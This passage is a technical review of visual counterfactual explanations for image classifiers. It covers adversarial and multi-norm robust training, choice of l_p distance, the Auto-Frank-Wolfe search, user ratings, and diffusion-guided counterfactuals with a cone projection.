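To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with three robust training methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model. As training got stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell first, while sensitivity to on-manifold changes stayed roughly constant. When on-manifold sensitivity began to fall too, accuracy dropped steeply. The networks' gradients were most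 similar to the diffusion model's at intermediate training strengths.

Boreiko and colleagues' networks fit this pattern, since clean accuracy falls by only 2.8 points as the training radius rises to 0.5, then by another 8.2 points as it rises to 1.0. Training at 1.0, like RATIO's out-distribution radius, probably penalises the network for responding to some class-specific features. However, Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients at single images rather than finished counterfactuals, and they did not prove that robust training must remove off-manifold sensitivity first.

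### Which distance to train against

The threat model matters much more on ImageNet. Boreiko and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, using an l_2 search with a budget of 12. In the table, "several distances" means a short extra round of training against both l_1 and l_∞ changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 2 | ID score | OD score | Average FID |
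|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.0% | 20.0 | 60.3 | 40.1 |
| l_∞, radius 4/255 | 62.4% | 18.3% | 9.1 | 34.9 | 22.0 |
| l_2, then l_1 | 56.9% | 40.3% | 9.5 | 28.5 | 19.0 |
| l_∞, then several distances | 57.6% | 44.5% | 7.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| l_2, then several distances | 57.5% | 44.6% | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |
| l_2, radius 3 | 57.9% | 45.7% | 8.4 | 22.8 | 15.6 |

Here the average FID almost always improves as l_2 robust accuracy increases. When the search uses the l_1.5 distance instead, the six networks rank in the same order by l_1.5 robust accuracy as by FID. This suggests that a classifier should be robust in the distance that the search uses. However, the evidence comes from only six networks, five of which derive from just two.

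The l_∞ network's weakness has a geometric explanation. Its threat model allows every value to change by 4/255 at once, a total l_2 distance of about 6.1, which is twice the radius used for l_2 training. But it excludes large changes to a few values. Changing four values across their whole range has an l_2 length of only 2, so an l_2 search for VCEs can make changes that the l_∞ network was not trained to resist.

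All the robust networks produce better pictures than the ordinary network, but they classify only 56.9% to 62.4% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary network. Their counterfactuals therefore explain a considerably less accurate classifier.

### Fine-tuning for several distances at once

The extra training round comes from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021). To make a network robust to l_1, l_2 and l_∞ changes, Croce and Hein run either the l_1 or the l_∞ attack on each batch of images and leave out the l_2 attack. The more obvious method, running all three attacks on every image and training on the worst result, takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

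Their justification starts from a linear classifier. Suppose that neither a change δ_1 from the l_1 ball nor a change δ_∞ from the l_∞ ball can flip its decision. A mixture of the two, such as 0.3·δ_1 + 0.7·δ_∞, moves the score by the same mixture of the two effects, so it can't flip the decision either. The classifier is then robust to all such mixtures, which cover far more than the two balls themselves. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 for l_1 and 8/255 for l_∞, the largest l_2 ball that fits inside the two balls together has a radius of 0.22. The largest one that fits inside the set of mixtures has a radius of about

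√(12 × 8/255) ≈ 0.61

which exceeds the 0.5 that researchers usually test. The ImageNet radii of 255 and 4/255 give exactly 2.

Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a guide. Croce and Hein tested it by fine-tuning one network with different pairs of radii for which it predicts the same l_2 radius, and the measured l_2 robustness was similar across the pairs.

The training program chooses the attack at random, favouring the one that currently does more damage:

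probability of the l_1 attack = r_1 / (r_1 + r_∞)

Here r_1 and r_∞ are the recent error rates under each attack. If l_1 attacks fool the network on 75% of images and l_∞ attacks on 50%, 60% of batches get the l_1 attack. Three passes through the training images are enough on CIFAR-10, and one is enough on ImageNet, if the network is already robust in at least one distance. Starting from an ordinary network gave low clean accuracy and uncompetitive robustness.

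Fine-tuning improves counterfactuals most where the original training left them weak. A single pass improved the l_∞ network's average FID on ImageNet from 22.0 to 15.6, level with the l_2 network. The l_2 network's l_2 counterfactuals barely improved, although its average FID for l_1.5 counterfactuals improved from 16.4 to 14.8. Fine-tuning the l_2 network against l_1 changes alone made its l_2 counterfactuals worse.

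The quality of l_2 counterfactuals depends on more than l_2 robustness. Fine-tuning GU, the large l_2-trained CIFAR-10 network, lowered its l_2 robust accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2% but raised its l_1 robust accuracy from 33.4% to 58.0%, and its average FID improved from 34.9 to 26.7. The benefit of covering more kinds of change evidently outweighed the small loss of l_2 robustness. RATIO's average FID was still better, at 19.1.

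### Robust networks with poor counterfactuals

Boreiko and colleagues also ran the l_2 search on published CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had made robust in quite different ways:

| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 0.5 | Average FID | Counterfactuals, judged by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | Ordinary | 97.4% | 0.0% | 69.7 | Nothing meaningful |
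| HenC | Common corruptions | 95.8% | 0.1% | 52.6 | Nothing meaningful |
| PAT | Adversarial, perceptual distance | 82.4% | 62.4% | 33.9 | Strong artefacts |
| RST-s | Random noise | 87.9% | 71.4% | 30.5 | Minimal changes, few class features |
| GU | Adversarial, l_2 | 94.7% | 81.7% | 34.9 | Among the best |
| GU, fine-tuned | Adversarial, several distances | 90.8% | 79.2% | 26.7 | Among the most realistic |

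HenC's training prepared it for common corruptions, such as blur or snow, but it has practically no resistance to adversarial changes, which are chosen to fool a particular network. Its failure therefore supports the view that a direct search needs *adversarial* robustness.

RST-s shows that adversarial robustness is not sufficient for good visual counterfactuals. Its l_2 robust accuracy of 71.4% is higher than that of all seven smaller networks, including those with clearly visible class features, so no threshold on robust accuracy could separate the good networks from the bad ones.

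The method behind RST-s comes from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. An ordinary classifier first labels 500,000 additional images, and a second network then trains on these and the original CIFAR-10 images with the loss

−log p_y(x) + β · E[ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + u)) ]

The noise u changes each value independently with a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, KL measures how much the noise changes the confidences, and β sets the weight of this term. The noise typically has an l_2 length of about 13.9, but because its direction is random, it typically moves the score of a linear classifier with weights w by only 0.25·‖w‖. The worst possible change of length 0.25 moves the score by the same amount. Training with noise can therefore make a network more robust to attacks that were not used in training.

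Carmon and colleagues' robustness guarantee, however, applies to a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, and not to the network itself. This may be why the counterfactuals are poor. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, ran a targeted search on a noise-trained ImageNet network and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at every step. The results resembled the target class. With σ = 0.25 they tended to have features scattered across the picture, while with σ = 1 they tended to show a single coherent object.

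Boreiko and colleagues mention no such averaging for RST-s. The class features may well be present in its averaged gradient but hidden by irregularities in the raw one. However, Kaur and colleagues also allowed larger changes. Their l_2 budget of 40 corresponds to about 26 levels per value if spread evenly, compared with about 11 for a budget of 2.5 on CIFAR-10. They also maximised the target's logit, which gave them better pictures than minimising the classification loss. Running the search on RST-s with and without averaging, at the same budget, would show whether averaging explains the difference. Kaur and colleagues' result still shows that legible changes are possible without adversarial training.

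*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which limits the attack by LPIPS, a distance that compares a network's internal responses to two images instead of their pixels. PAT aims to cover roughly all changes that people wouldn't notice, and so to protect against attacks not used in training. It partly succeeds. Across eight such attacks, Croce and Hein measured an average accuracy of 33.9% for PAT, 29.6% for an l_2-trained network and 40.4% for one trained with their own method.

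Robustness to unfamiliar attacks evidently doesn't guarantee clean counterfactuals either. One possible reason is that a modest change in pixels can be a large change in LPIPS. PAT's training never covers such changes, but an l_2 search can still make them. Nobody has tested this explanation on PAT's artefacts.

Neither failure can be seen from FID alone, because PAT and RST-s have better average FID scores than GU. The networks that work best, judged by eye, were all trained on worst-case pixel changes, with a moderate radius and a threat model that includes changes concentrated on a few pixels. This is a pattern across about 20 networks, not a controlled result, because the published classifiers also differ in size and training data.

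### Training for the explanations themselves

In all these networks, legible counterfactuals are a side effect of robustness. The link also seems to run the other way. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and the classifiers became significantly more robust. Adding the same objective to adversarial training raised robustness further.

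In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues train the network on counterfactuals. The energy term separates real examples from finished counterfactuals. They also save the last point on the path to each counterfactual at which no input value has moved by more than ε, and train the network to assign that point the original class. Each search therefore produces both a counterfactual and an adversarial example.

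Altmeyer and colleagues tested their training method on four artificial data sets, four tables of personal, financial or housing data, and MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. They measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of its target class. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced implausibility by 59% on one artificial data set and by about 10% on three of the four tables, but by only 6% on MNIST. A second measure, which compares whole sets of examples, was too noisy on MNIST to be informative. For one example digit, only the counterfactuals from their method were recognisable by eye.

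Robustness improved more consistently. The networks withstood attacks much better on the tabular datasets and MNIST, and clean accuracy hardly changed except on one tabular dataset. When Altmeyer and colleagues removed parts of the objective, they found that the energy term accounted for most of the gain in plausibility and that the adversarial term contributed some on MNIST and one tabular dataset.

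The method also lets users mark some inputs as unchangeable. On MNIST, protecting the top and bottom five rows of pixels roughly halved the network's sensitivity to them. But counterfactuals that did not change those rows had to be 35% farther from the original image than on the ordinary network, probably because small adversarial changes no longer worked.

This is encouraging for tabular data but provides little evidence about photographs. MNIST was the only image collection, the networks were simple, and the main comparison was with ordinary training. Altmeyer and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat specialised robust networks.

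*Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2023) uses real photographs but only two classes, damaged and undamaged. It trains two networks against each other. A generator redraws each photograph to look like it belongs to the other class, with a penalty on the l_1 size of the change. The classifier is trained to sort real photographs into the two classes and put the generator's pictures into a third class, "fake", so the generator has to make its changes convincing.

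The generator convincingly added or removed worm damage in a set of more than 5,800 pictures of apples. The best classifier was 97.9% accurate, compared with 98.0% after ordinary training, and it withstood PGD attacks better. Smaller classifiers lost much more accuracy, with ResNet-18 falling from 93.2% to 83.6%. Some pairs of networks failed to train.

Bischof and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of cracked concrete, locating each crack from the difference between the photograph and its counterfactual. The overlap with the true cracks was only 12% lower than for the best networks trained on hand-drawn outlines, although this method was trained only on the labels "damaged" and "undamaged". They also recommend the "fake" score as a dependable measure of uncertainty, but its correlation with the classifier's loss was only 0.08 to 0.10, which is too weak for that purpose.

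Since the generator produces these counterfactuals, they don't show whether the classifier's own gradient has become interpretable. The generator learns which changes alter the classifier's decision, but it also has to make the image look real, so it may add details of a crack that had no influence on the decision.

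## Choosing the distance measure and solving the search

Even with a robust classifier, the way the search measures the size of a change can make a counterfactual hard to interpret. Boreiko and colleagues ran the search from cougar to cheetah on a robust ImageNet network with an l_2 budget. The confidence in "cheetah" reached 0.99, but the changes covered the whole picture, including areas unrelated to the animal. A viewer can't tell whether the classifier relies on the background or the search changed it only because the budget allowed it.

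An l_1 budget causes the opposite problem. In another example, Boreiko and colleagues took a photograph of a dung beetle that the network had labelled "tiger beetle" and searched for changes that would move it to the correct class. The l_1 search gave single pixels extreme, unnatural colours and reached a confidence of 0.88. As a compromise, they propose the l_p distance with p = 1.5. For the same photograph, this search reached 0.99 with changes that were sparse but still followed the insect.

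### How the distance divides the budget

Near the current image, a small change δ raises the logarithm of the target confidence by about w·δ, where w is the gradient. Suppose three pixel values have gradient entries of 4, 2 and 1, and ignore for now that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Increasing δ_i raises the log-confidence at the rate w_i and uses up the budget, measured as Σ|δ_i|^p, at the rate p·δ_i^(p−1). In the best division, the ratio of these two rates is the same for every value, since otherwise the search could gain by moving budget from one value to another. For p above 1, this makes

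δ_i proportional to w_i^(1/(p−1))

The exponent is 1 for l_2 and 2 for l_1.5. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, and at p = 1 the value with the largest gradient gets everything. With a budget of 0.5, the best steps are:

| Distance | Division | Change to the three values |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 4 : 2 : 1 | 0.44, 0.22, 0.11 |
| l_1.5 | 16 : 4 : 1 | 0.46, 0.11, 0.03 |
| l_1 | 1 : 0 : 0 | 0.50, 0, 0 |

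The difference is much larger in a full-size photograph because the background contains many values. Suppose 15,000 values on the animal have a gradient of 10 and 135,000 values in the background have a gradient of 1. An l_2 step changes each background value a tenth as much as each value on the animal, but the background still accounts for 47% of the total change. An l_1.5 step changes each background value a hundredth as much as each value on the animal, which reduces the background's share to 8%.

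The budgets also need to be comparable. Boreiko and colleagues chose them so that the average target confidence was high and the changes were visible. On ImageNet, they allow the following:

| Distance | Budget | Values it could move across their whole range | Shift if spread over all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 400 | 400 | 0.7 of 256 levels |
| l_1.5 | 50 | 354 | 4.5 levels |
| l_2 | 12 | 144 | 7.9 levels |

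The changes in the l_1.5 counterfactuals had an average l_2 length of 11.0, close to the budget of 12 for the l_2 counterfactuals. The two kinds of counterfactual therefore differ mainly in where they change the image rather than by how much.

### A search without a projection

The searches described so far use projected gradient descent or its refinement Auto-PGD, so they must project the result back into the budget after each step. Liang (2023), in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, notes that efficient projections exist for p = 1, 2 and ∞, but mostly can't be derived analytically for other l_p distances.

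The difficulty at p = 1.5 is easy to see. Suppose a gradient step has raised a pixel value by u_i in total, and the whole change is now too large. The nearest allowed change z_i satisfies

z_i + 1.5 · μ · √z_i = u_i

where μ is one number shared by all 150,528 values, just large enough to bring the whole change back within the budget. Because the equation contains both z_i and its square root, no simple formula gives μ. A program could find it by repeated approximation, but would have to do so after every step.

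Boreiko and colleagues avoid the projection by using the Frank–Wolfe method. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) had already used it for the inner attack in adversarial training, since it needs no projection and works with any l_p norm. Each iteration has two parts, where w is the gradient at the current image x_k:

s_k = the allowed image s with the largest w · s

x_(k+1) = (1 − γ_k) · x_k + γ_k · s_k

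The first line finds the best image s_k in the entire allowed set under a linear approximation of the log-confidence. The second moves the current image x_k only a fraction γ_k of the way to s_k, because the approximation gets worse with distance. Since the allowed set is convex and contains both x_k and s_k, it also contains every image on the straight line between them, so no projection is needed.

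Each iteration uses a new gradient, which gives a different s_k. The final image blends many of them, so its changes are usually less concentrated than the 16:4:1 split of a single step.

### How the step size adapts

Some earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks used the same γ throughout, while Tsiligkaridis and Roberts reduced it as γ_0/(γ_0 + k), where k is the iteration number. Neither schedule accounts for how many iterations remain, and the user has to tune γ_0. Boreiko and colleagues' Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW) takes its step-size rule from Auto-PGD. At set checkpoints, it tests whether the target confidence has been improving. If progress has stalled, it reduces the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

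In the main text of the final paper, the step size is

γ_k = M / (2 + √k)

where M is the number that the program adapts. With M = 2, the step starts at 1, meaning a jump all the way to s_0, and falls to 0.5 at k = 4 and 0.2 at k = 64 even if M never changes. The appendix prints M/√(k + 2) instead. With M = 2, that would give 1.41 and 1.15 in the first two iterations, so the search would overshoot s_k and could leave the allowed set. The formula in the main text is therefore more plausible.

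Boreiko and colleagues compared the optimisers on 1,000 ImageNet images, using an l_2 budget so that they could include Auto-PGD. After 75 iterations, AFW had reached a higher average log-confidence than all 15 versions of Frank–Wolfe with preset schedules, though Auto-PGD did slightly better than AFW. On CIFAR-10, two of the preset schedules beat AFW, but finding them required tuning for that classifier and budget.

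Boreiko and colleagues therefore used Auto-PGD for l_1 and l_2 counterfactuals and AFW for l_1.5, each with five random restarts of 75 iterations, and kept the image with the highest target confidence. Comparisons between l_1.5 and the other two distances therefore also involve a change of optimiser. This probably matters little, because the two optimisers reached similar final confidences when both were run on 10,000 l_2 counterfactuals.

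### The linear step inside the pixel range

Finding s_k means choosing the change δ to the original image x that makes w·δ as large as possible. The change must have an l_p length of at most ε, and every value of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1. Earlier Frank–Wolfe attacks handled only the first limit and then clipped any value that had left the pixel range. Boreiko and colleagues' Proposition 1 handles both limits exactly, for any p above 1:

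δ_i = sign(w_i) · min{ r_i, (|w_i| / (p · μ))^(1/(p−1)) }

The parts of the formula do the following:

- sign(w_i) moves each value in the direction that raises the target confidence, and leaves it alone if its gradient is zero.
- r_i is the room left in that direction, 1 − x_i for an increase and x_i for a decrease.
- The second term inside the minimum is the change that the value would get without a pixel limit. It follows the same power rule that produced 16:4:1.
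- μ sets the overall scale. A larger μ makes the changes smaller, and the program chooses μ so that they use exactly the whole budget.

In an example with the same gradient entries 4, 2 and 1, p = 1.5 and a budget of 0.5, the first pixel value starts at 0.8 and the others at 0.5. Without pixel limits, the step would be 0.46, 0.11 and 0.03, which would push the first value to 1.26, above the maximum of 1. Clipping reduces the step to 0.20, 0.11 and 0.03, which has an l_1.5 length of only 0.26, leaving almost half the budget unused. Proposition 1 assigns the unused part to the other two values, still in the ratio 4:1, so the step becomes 0.20, 0.38 and 0.10. This increases the predicted rise in log-confidence from 1.06 to 1.66.

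A value reaches its pixel limit when μ falls below |w_i|/(p · r_i^(p−1)). In the example, these thresholds are 5.96, 1.89 and 0.94. To find μ, the program first sorts the thresholds. Between two neighbouring thresholds, the same values are always at their limits, so the program can solve for μ directly. Here μ is 2.16, so only the first value is at its limit. If the budget is large enough for every value with a non-zero gradient to reach its limit, they all do and μ is zero.

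Sorting is the slowest part, taking O(d log d) operations for d pixel values. That is a few million for an ImageNet picture, far fewer than a 50-layer network needs to classify it once. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an l_2 budget, the exact step consistently gave slightly higher confidences than clipping. Boreiko and colleagues expect clipping to do more harm when p is close to 1, where the steps concentrate on fewer values and so reach the pixel limits more often.

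### Do the changes land on the object?

To measure where the changes fall, Boreiko and colleagues used ImageNet-S, which provides hand-checked, pixel-level object outlines for ImageNet pictures. They selected 2,048 images containing a single object and searched for counterfactuals towards related classes. With l_1.5, 57% of the total change fell on the object, compared with 45% with l_2. The average distance of the change from the object, counting changes on the object as zero, was 14.4 pixels for l_1.5 and 21.2 for l_2.

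Another score measures how well the changes also cover the object. It takes the most strongly changed pixels that together account for 95% of the change, then divides their overlap with the object by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1. The l_1.5 changes scored 0.38, the l_2 changes 0.35 and the l_1 changes only 0.05, because the l_1 changes were well placed but touched too few pixels.

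Using l_1.5 therefore helps, but 43% of the resulting changes still fall outside the object. Some of these may be necessary, for example if the target class has a different outline. The measurements also count changes on the object as better whether or not the classifier relies on the object. If a classifier uses the background, an explanation that leaves the background unchanged is less faithful. Reassuringly, l_2 searches also revealed the spurious features that Boreiko and colleagues found with l_1.5, though l_1 searches mostly produced artefacts.

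*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* allows changes only within a chosen region, whereas a distance measure such as l_1.5 only discourages changes to the background. The paper argues that widely dispersed changes prevent clear conclusions and encourage confirmation bias, since viewers may notice only the change they expected. With a fixed region, a changed decision can't depend on edits elsewhere, but someone still has to choose which region to test.

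FID supports l_1.5 less strongly, because the scores are clearly worse for l_1 but hardly differ between l_1.5 and l_2. On the ImageNet network fine-tuned for several distances, l_1 had an average score of 22.6, far worse than l_1.5 and l_2, which were within a point of each other. The l_1.5 search scored better than l_2 only after the fine-tuning, so it seems to need a classifier that also withstands more concentrated changes. For the fine-tuned GU network on CIFAR-10, the paper gives an l_1.5 score of 26.3 in one table and 28.8 in another, on either side of the l_2 score of 26.7.

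On an ordinary classifier, the l_1.5 score can be misleading. BiT-M's ID score was 12.2 with l_1.5 and 55.4 with l_2, although neither search produced meaningful features. Boreiko and colleagues explain that the l_1.5 search reached full confidence well before using up its budget, so it hardly changed the photographs.

### Ratings by 18 researchers

Boreiko and colleagues also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 ImageNet images. For each image, participants saw l_1, l_1.5 and l_2 versions. They marked which looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle yet understandable changes. They could choose several versions or none.

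| Judgement | l_1 | l_1.5 | l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Meaningful features | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle, yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The participants clearly preferred l_1.5 and l_2 to l_1. Those two differed most in subtlety, which fits the purpose of a sparser distance, and were practically equal in meaningful features. An earlier version of the paper reports higher percentages, including 49.4% for the realism of l_1.5, but the order of the distances is the same for every question.

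Even the best distance produced images that participants judged unrealistic more than 60% of the time. The sample was also small and made up of machine-learning researchers, who may recognise a faint texture as a class feature where a doctor or an ordinary user would see damage to the picture. Participants judged only how the images looked, so the study can't show whether l_1.5 helps people predict the classifier's decisions or find its mistakes.

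### What a larger budget can and cannot do

In one example, Boreiko and colleagues started from a photograph of a coral reef that the network had labelled "Gila monster", with a confidence of only 0.12. They searched towards two other geological formations at three l_1.5 budgets:

| Target class | Budget 50 | Budget 75 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Volcano | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

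For the volcano, the rounded confidence stops rising at a budget of 75, so it can't be used to judge whether a larger budget improves the picture. A larger budget may complete a shape that was only hinted at, but it also moves the image further from the original.

Doubling the budget from 50 to 100 allows almost three times as many values to move across their whole range, 1,000 instead of 354. This is still far too few for some pairs of classes. In one example, the search had to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball, which meant making black and white pixels yellow. To turn a white pixel pure yellow, its blue value must drop from 1 to 0. If the ball were entirely white and filled a quarter of the picture, about 12,500 blue values would have to drop this far, which requires an l_1.5 budget of about 540.

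The classifier's confidence was some indication of this failure, since after calibration it stayed below 80% even at the largest budget, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reach at least 97%. Other failures are partial. A compass gained the digits of a digital watch without becoming one, which still shows what the classifier associates with the target. In a picture of a flagpole, the search drew a faint crutch over the pole because the scene had no sensible place for one.

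Boreiko and colleagues reduce such failures by choosing related target classes. They use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to form groups of 3 to 10 ImageNet classes under a common heading, such as "geological formation". Even within these groups, some changes were nearly impossible with the available budget.

The search handles distant class pairs better on CIFAR-10, where it could often turn a deer into a bird or a ship into a cat. The budget there allows somewhat larger changes per value, since an l_1.5 distance of 6 could shift every value by about 7 levels, compared with 4.5 for the standard ImageNet budget. But an ImageNet budget of 100 allows 9 levels, and the search still fails on the soccer ball. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the easier changes to CIFAR-10's low resolution. A few dozen pixels can suggest a bird's head in a picture 32 pixels wide, whereas a full-size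 photograph also needs a convincing beak, eye and feathers.

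## Using a robust classifier to explain an ordinary one

People usually want to explain the classifier they already use, which is typically an ordinary one chosen for its accuracy. A robust classifier gives clearer counterfactuals, but it is a different network. It may assign the same photograph to a different class, or to the same class based on different features, so its counterfactuals are weak evidence of how the ordinary classifier works.

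Robust classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on clean photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary classifiers with those on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. The most robust ImageNet classifier on the list gets 78.8% of clean photographs right, and 62.1% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The best ordinary classifier gets 91.0% of clean photographs right, 12.2 points more, so the two must disagree on at least 12% of them. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. The 30 robust ImageNet classifiers are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

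Robust accuracy can exceed the figures in the ranking. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% with a one-billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. But all these results are for l_∞ changes, and l_∞ robustness alone gives weaker counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues' preferred network, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for several distances at once, classifies only about 58% of clean photographs correctly. By comparison, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, list accuracies of 87.3% for a Swin transformer and 87.8% for a ConvNeXt, two ordinary networks that people might want to explain.

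Two methods explain the ordinary classifier and use a robust network only as an aid. One uses the robust network's gradient, and the other uses a distance measure based on its features.

### Guiding a diffusion model

The gradient method comes from the group behind RATIO and the l_1.5 search. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, call it DVCE. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise step by step. To train one, researchers mix clean images x_0 with random noise n:

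x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · n

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises, so the image gradually disappears into the noise. The network learns to estimate n from x_t. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and works backwards.

DVCE instead applies only the first 100 of 200 noising steps to the original photograph, then removes the noise. At the halfway point, the rough layout survives but the details can change. Augustin and colleagues also tried applying a quarter and three quarters of the steps, and found that half best balanced staying close to the original with showing the target class.

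Every denoising step needs advice from the classifier, which has never learned to deal with noisy images. DVCE therefore estimates the clean image first, by solving the equation above for x_0 with the network's noise estimate n̂:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · n̂) / √a_t

Suppose a_t is 0.36, a clean value is 0.5 and the noise is 1.0. The noisy value is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the estimated clean value is (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.6 = 0.63, which is much closer to 0.5 than the noisy value is.

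The program feeds this estimate to the classifier and computes two gradients with respect to the noisy image. The first, v, is the direction that raises the logarithm of the target confidence. The second, d, is the direction that increases the l_1 distance from the original photograph. DVCE scales both to length 1 and combines them with fixed weights:

g = 0.1 · v/‖v‖ − 0.15 · d/‖d‖

The scaling is needed because raw gradients vary greatly in length. The gradient of the log-confidence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target confidence, so it becomes about 50 times shorter as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. No single weight suits both ends of that range. Augustin and colleagues use Blended Diffusion, an earlier image-editing method that doesn't rescale the gradients, to illustrate the problem. When they used it to try to turn a weasel into a guinea pig, raising the distance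 weight from 100 to 500 cut the confidence from 0.86 to 0.12 with one classifier weight, but raised it from 0.93 to 0.97 with another. DVCE reached a confidence of 1.00 with the settings it uses for every image.

Finally, DVCE shifts the denoising step. The diffusion model describes the next, slightly cleaner image by a normal distribution with mean μ and variances Σ. DVCE replaces the mean with

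μ + Σ · ‖μ‖ · g

and draws the next image from the shifted distribution. The factor ‖μ‖ ties the size of the push to the size of the image values, while Σ gives a larger push to the values about which the diffusion model is less certain. The program repeats all this until no noise is left. Because each step involves a random draw, repeated runs give slightly different counterfactuals. The diffusion model learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels, so information about the target class has to come from a classifier.

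### Why removing the noise was not enough

With an ordinary Swin transformer as the only classifier, this procedure hardly changed the image. When Augustin and colleagues searched from a ladybug towards "weevil", the Swin's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99 without any meaningful change to the image. When they searched from a ringlet butterfly towards "monarch", its confidence in "monarch" reached only 0.47.

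Estimating the clean image gives the classifier an input more like the images it was trained on, but an ordinary classifier remains as sensitive to faint patterns as before.

The diffusion model fails to erase such patterns, even though it learned to remove noise. Augustin and colleagues don't examine why. A likely reason is that the classifier alters the image again at every step, including the last few, when the diffusion model changes it very little. The patterns are also much fainter than the noise that the model learned to remove.

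### The cone projection

To get visible changes, DVCE computes a second gradient, w, which raises the target confidence of a robust classifier. Because following w alone would explain the robust classifier rather than the ordinary one, DVCE uses the direction closest to w that lies within an angle α of the ordinary classifier's gradient, v. All directions within that angle form a cone around v.

If w is already inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. Otherwise it first separates out the part of w at right angles to v:

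r = w − (w·v / ‖v‖²) · v

The closest direction in the cone lies on its edge, in the plane that contains v and w:

u = cos α · v/‖v‖ + sin α · r/‖r‖

The projection of w onto the direction u is (u·w) · u. DVCE then rescales the projection to length 1, so only the direction u matters.

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles and α is 30°, the angle that Augustin and colleagues use throughout. Then w·v is zero, r equals w, and

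u = 0.87 · v/‖v‖ + 0.5 · w/‖w‖

To first order, a small step of length η along u changes the ordinary classifier's log-confidence by

v · ηu = η · (0.87 · ‖v‖ + 0.5 · 0) = 0.87 · η · ‖v‖

This is positive, and 87% of the largest increase that any step of that length could produce. The robust classifier's log-confidence also rises, by 0.5 · η · ‖w‖. The 87% doesn't depend on v and w being at right angles, because u is always 30° from v when the projection is active.

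If v and w are more than 120° apart, however, u·w is negative, and the published formula gives a step that points away from the cone and lowers the ordinary classifier's confidence, although the paper states that the projection always raises it. This error probably matters little, since two networks trained on the same classes should rarely have almost opposite gradients. The calculation also covers only the classifier's contribution to the step. The pull back towards the original, the unequal variances in Σ and the random draw can all change the final step.

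With the projection, the Swin's confidence reached 0.99 for the weevil and 0.98 for the monarch, and both pictures showed features of the target class. Augustin and colleagues varied the angle from 1° to 50° for an ordinary ConvNeXt. At 15° or less, the robust part of the step has a weight of at most 0.26, and the pictures often lacked class-specific features. At 30° or more, such features appeared in every example. Augustin and colleagues chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the classifier they wanted to explain.

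To measure how often the method succeeds, Väth and colleagues changed 50 photographs from each of six classes towards a related class and counted how many the classifier then assigned to that target class. The share was 95% for ConvNeXt, 90% for Swin and 99% for AlexNet, an older ordinary network. It was only 45% for SimCLR, a network that learned its features without labels. Almost none of the SimCLR failures kept their original class, so most were assigned to some third class.

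### Where the visible features come from

The angle of 30° may make the explanation look more faithful than it is. In the right-angle case, 75% of the step's squared length comes from the ordinary classifier, but this share doesn't measure what people see. Suppose a change to a 256-by-256-pixel picture has a total length of 10. The ordinary part, with length 8.7, would move each value by about 5 of 256 levels if it were spread evenly over all 196,608 values. The robust part, with length 5, would move each value it touched by about 18 levels if it fell on 5,000 values around an animal's head. A viewer would mainly notice the robust part, and the diffusion model may remove some of the ordinary part.

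The visible features could therefore come from the robust classifier while the ordinary classifier changes its decision because of the faint pattern underneath. Someone who sees new spots on a cat would then wrongly conclude that the ordinary classifier relies on spots.

In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found that the angle between the two classifiers' gradients exceeded 60° in 97.7% of cases. The projection is therefore almost always active, so the robust classifier contributes to nearly every step. Farid and colleagues conclude that the changes can't be attributed to the ordinary classifier alone.

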